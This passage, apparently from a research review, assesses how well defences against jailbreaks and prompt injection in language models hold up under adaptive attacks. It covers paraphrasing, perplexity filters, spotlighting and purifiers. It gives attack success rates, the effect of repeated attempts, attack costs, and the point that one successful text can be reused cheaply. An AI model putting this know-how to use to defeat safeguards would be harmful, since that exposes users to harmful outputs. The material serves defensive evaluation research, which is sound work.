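In several cells the informed attack did worse than the uninformed one. The Google researchers suspect that some defences give the search a noisy signal without making the model safer, as happened with gradients on images. An informed attacker can still use the uninformed attack, so the fairest measure of each defence is its highest figure in either row: 95% for paraphrasing, nearly 100% for the perplexity filter and 82% for spotlighting. The filter did badly partly because Google set it to flag only 1% of ordinary texts, far fewer than Jain and colleagues had accepted.

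Spotlighting's markers also break up the attacker's tokens, so this is perhaps the closest thing to a well-resourced adaptive test of retokenisation. Actor Critic's success rate rose from 18% to 82% once it could search with the markers in place. A plain warning at the end of the prompt was much more effective, with the best attack succeeding 10.8% of the time, though the researchers caution that the warning may suit this simple scenario too well.

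In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. The 12 include spotlighting but not paraphrasing or retokenisation. Like Jain and colleagues, they found gradient-based search on text unreliable, and they recommend other methods. However, they reach the opposite conclusion from Jain and colleagues about the defences.

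Sometimes an attacker needs only a few more tries to succeed. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) gave a small attacking model ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests. They applied spotlighting to the user's own message, a use its designers had not intended.

| Target model | Defence | Fixed prompts, one try (%) | Up to ten attempts (%) |
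|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 34.0 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Spotlighting | 20.3 | 56.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 21.7 | 47.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Spotlighting | 7.0 | 31.3 |

The success rate after ten attempts on Qwen is much lower than the 90% expected if each attempt had an independent 20.3% chance, presumably because some requests are far harder than others. Most of the rise in success came from repetition. In a sample of 100 requests to the undefended Qwen, an attacker who saw the replies succeeded on 72, and one who never saw them succeeded on 70. The ten attempts took about four minutes per request on one consumer graphics card. Bayoumi and colleagues tested paraphrasing only with the fixed prompts.

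### Whether a higher price counts as a defence

Jain and colleagues argue that a defence is worth having if it makes attacks take much more computation. They would test defences against attackers who have limited computing power and cannot see the model's weights or key parts of the defence. Their reasons are that companies keep the weights of commercial models secret, and that someone who has an open model's weights can train its refusals away and doesn't need a suffix. They add that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID owe much of their security to secret parameters.

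Ehghaghi and colleagues take a similar view, borrowing from computer security the idea of a work factor, the effort needed to break a system. They argue that defenders should aim to make attacks take too much effort for realistic attackers, rather than aim for perfect robustness.

Nasr and colleagues set a stricter standard. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes a lot of computation, as with encryption, but only if that computation is infeasible for an attacker. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break within 24 hours does not meet this standard.

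The budget standard is reasonable when an attacker must pay for each attack separately, but attackers can often reuse one. The Google researchers tested each text on 500 simulated conversations, so the 95.2% against paraphrasing came from a single text. They estimated that finding a highly successful text for the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost under $10. If a defence raised that to $1,000, an attacker who sent the text to 10,000 people would pay ten cents per person. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), which also measures attacks by their computation, acknowledges that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as requiring no computation.

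In experiments by Bayoumi and colleagues, only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen also worked when replayed once on Llama behind the same defence. This low transfer rate helps defenders when an attacker moves between models, but it helps less when thousands of people use the same assistant.

Estimates of how much computation an attack needs also go out of date. In 2023 Jain and colleagues cited DiffPure as a defence that nobody had broken because attacking it took too much computation. That same year, Lee and Kim sharply reduced its accuracy by computing gradients more efficiently.

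Paraphrasing does poorly even by the looser standard, because it turned out to take little effort to defeat. The windowed perplexity filter does better, but only against suffixes, and an attacker can write in English instead. It would still be useful to report the attacker's budget with every success rate. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes stating how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed on, say, 90% of harmful requests, since two attacks with similar results on the first try can need very different numbers of attempts.

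A few text defences hold however much computation the attacker uses, but only within narrow limits. The shared codes of Jones and colleagues work against typos, and erase-and-check works against suffixes up to a fixed length if its filter recognises the harmful request without the suffix. Jain and colleagues asked whether someone could prove that attacks on other defences also need some minimum amount of computation. For paraphrasing, tests since then have only shown that attacks can succeed with less computation than previously known.

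### Purifiers without an adaptive test

Alotaibi and Ahmed reported in June 2026 that no published adaptive attack had broken DiffuseDef or MaskPure, the two main diffusion-style purifiers for text classifiers. The same was true of CoDefend, the purifier for vision-language models. No such attack seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

Alotaibi and Ahmed treat this as a gap in testing and propose adapting the image attacks that compute gradients through every denoising step. These attacks should be easiest to adapt to DiffuseDef, which works on continuous vectors and already did worse against general-purpose gradient attacks. MaskPure replaces whole words, so an attacker would have to approximate its gradients or attack without them.
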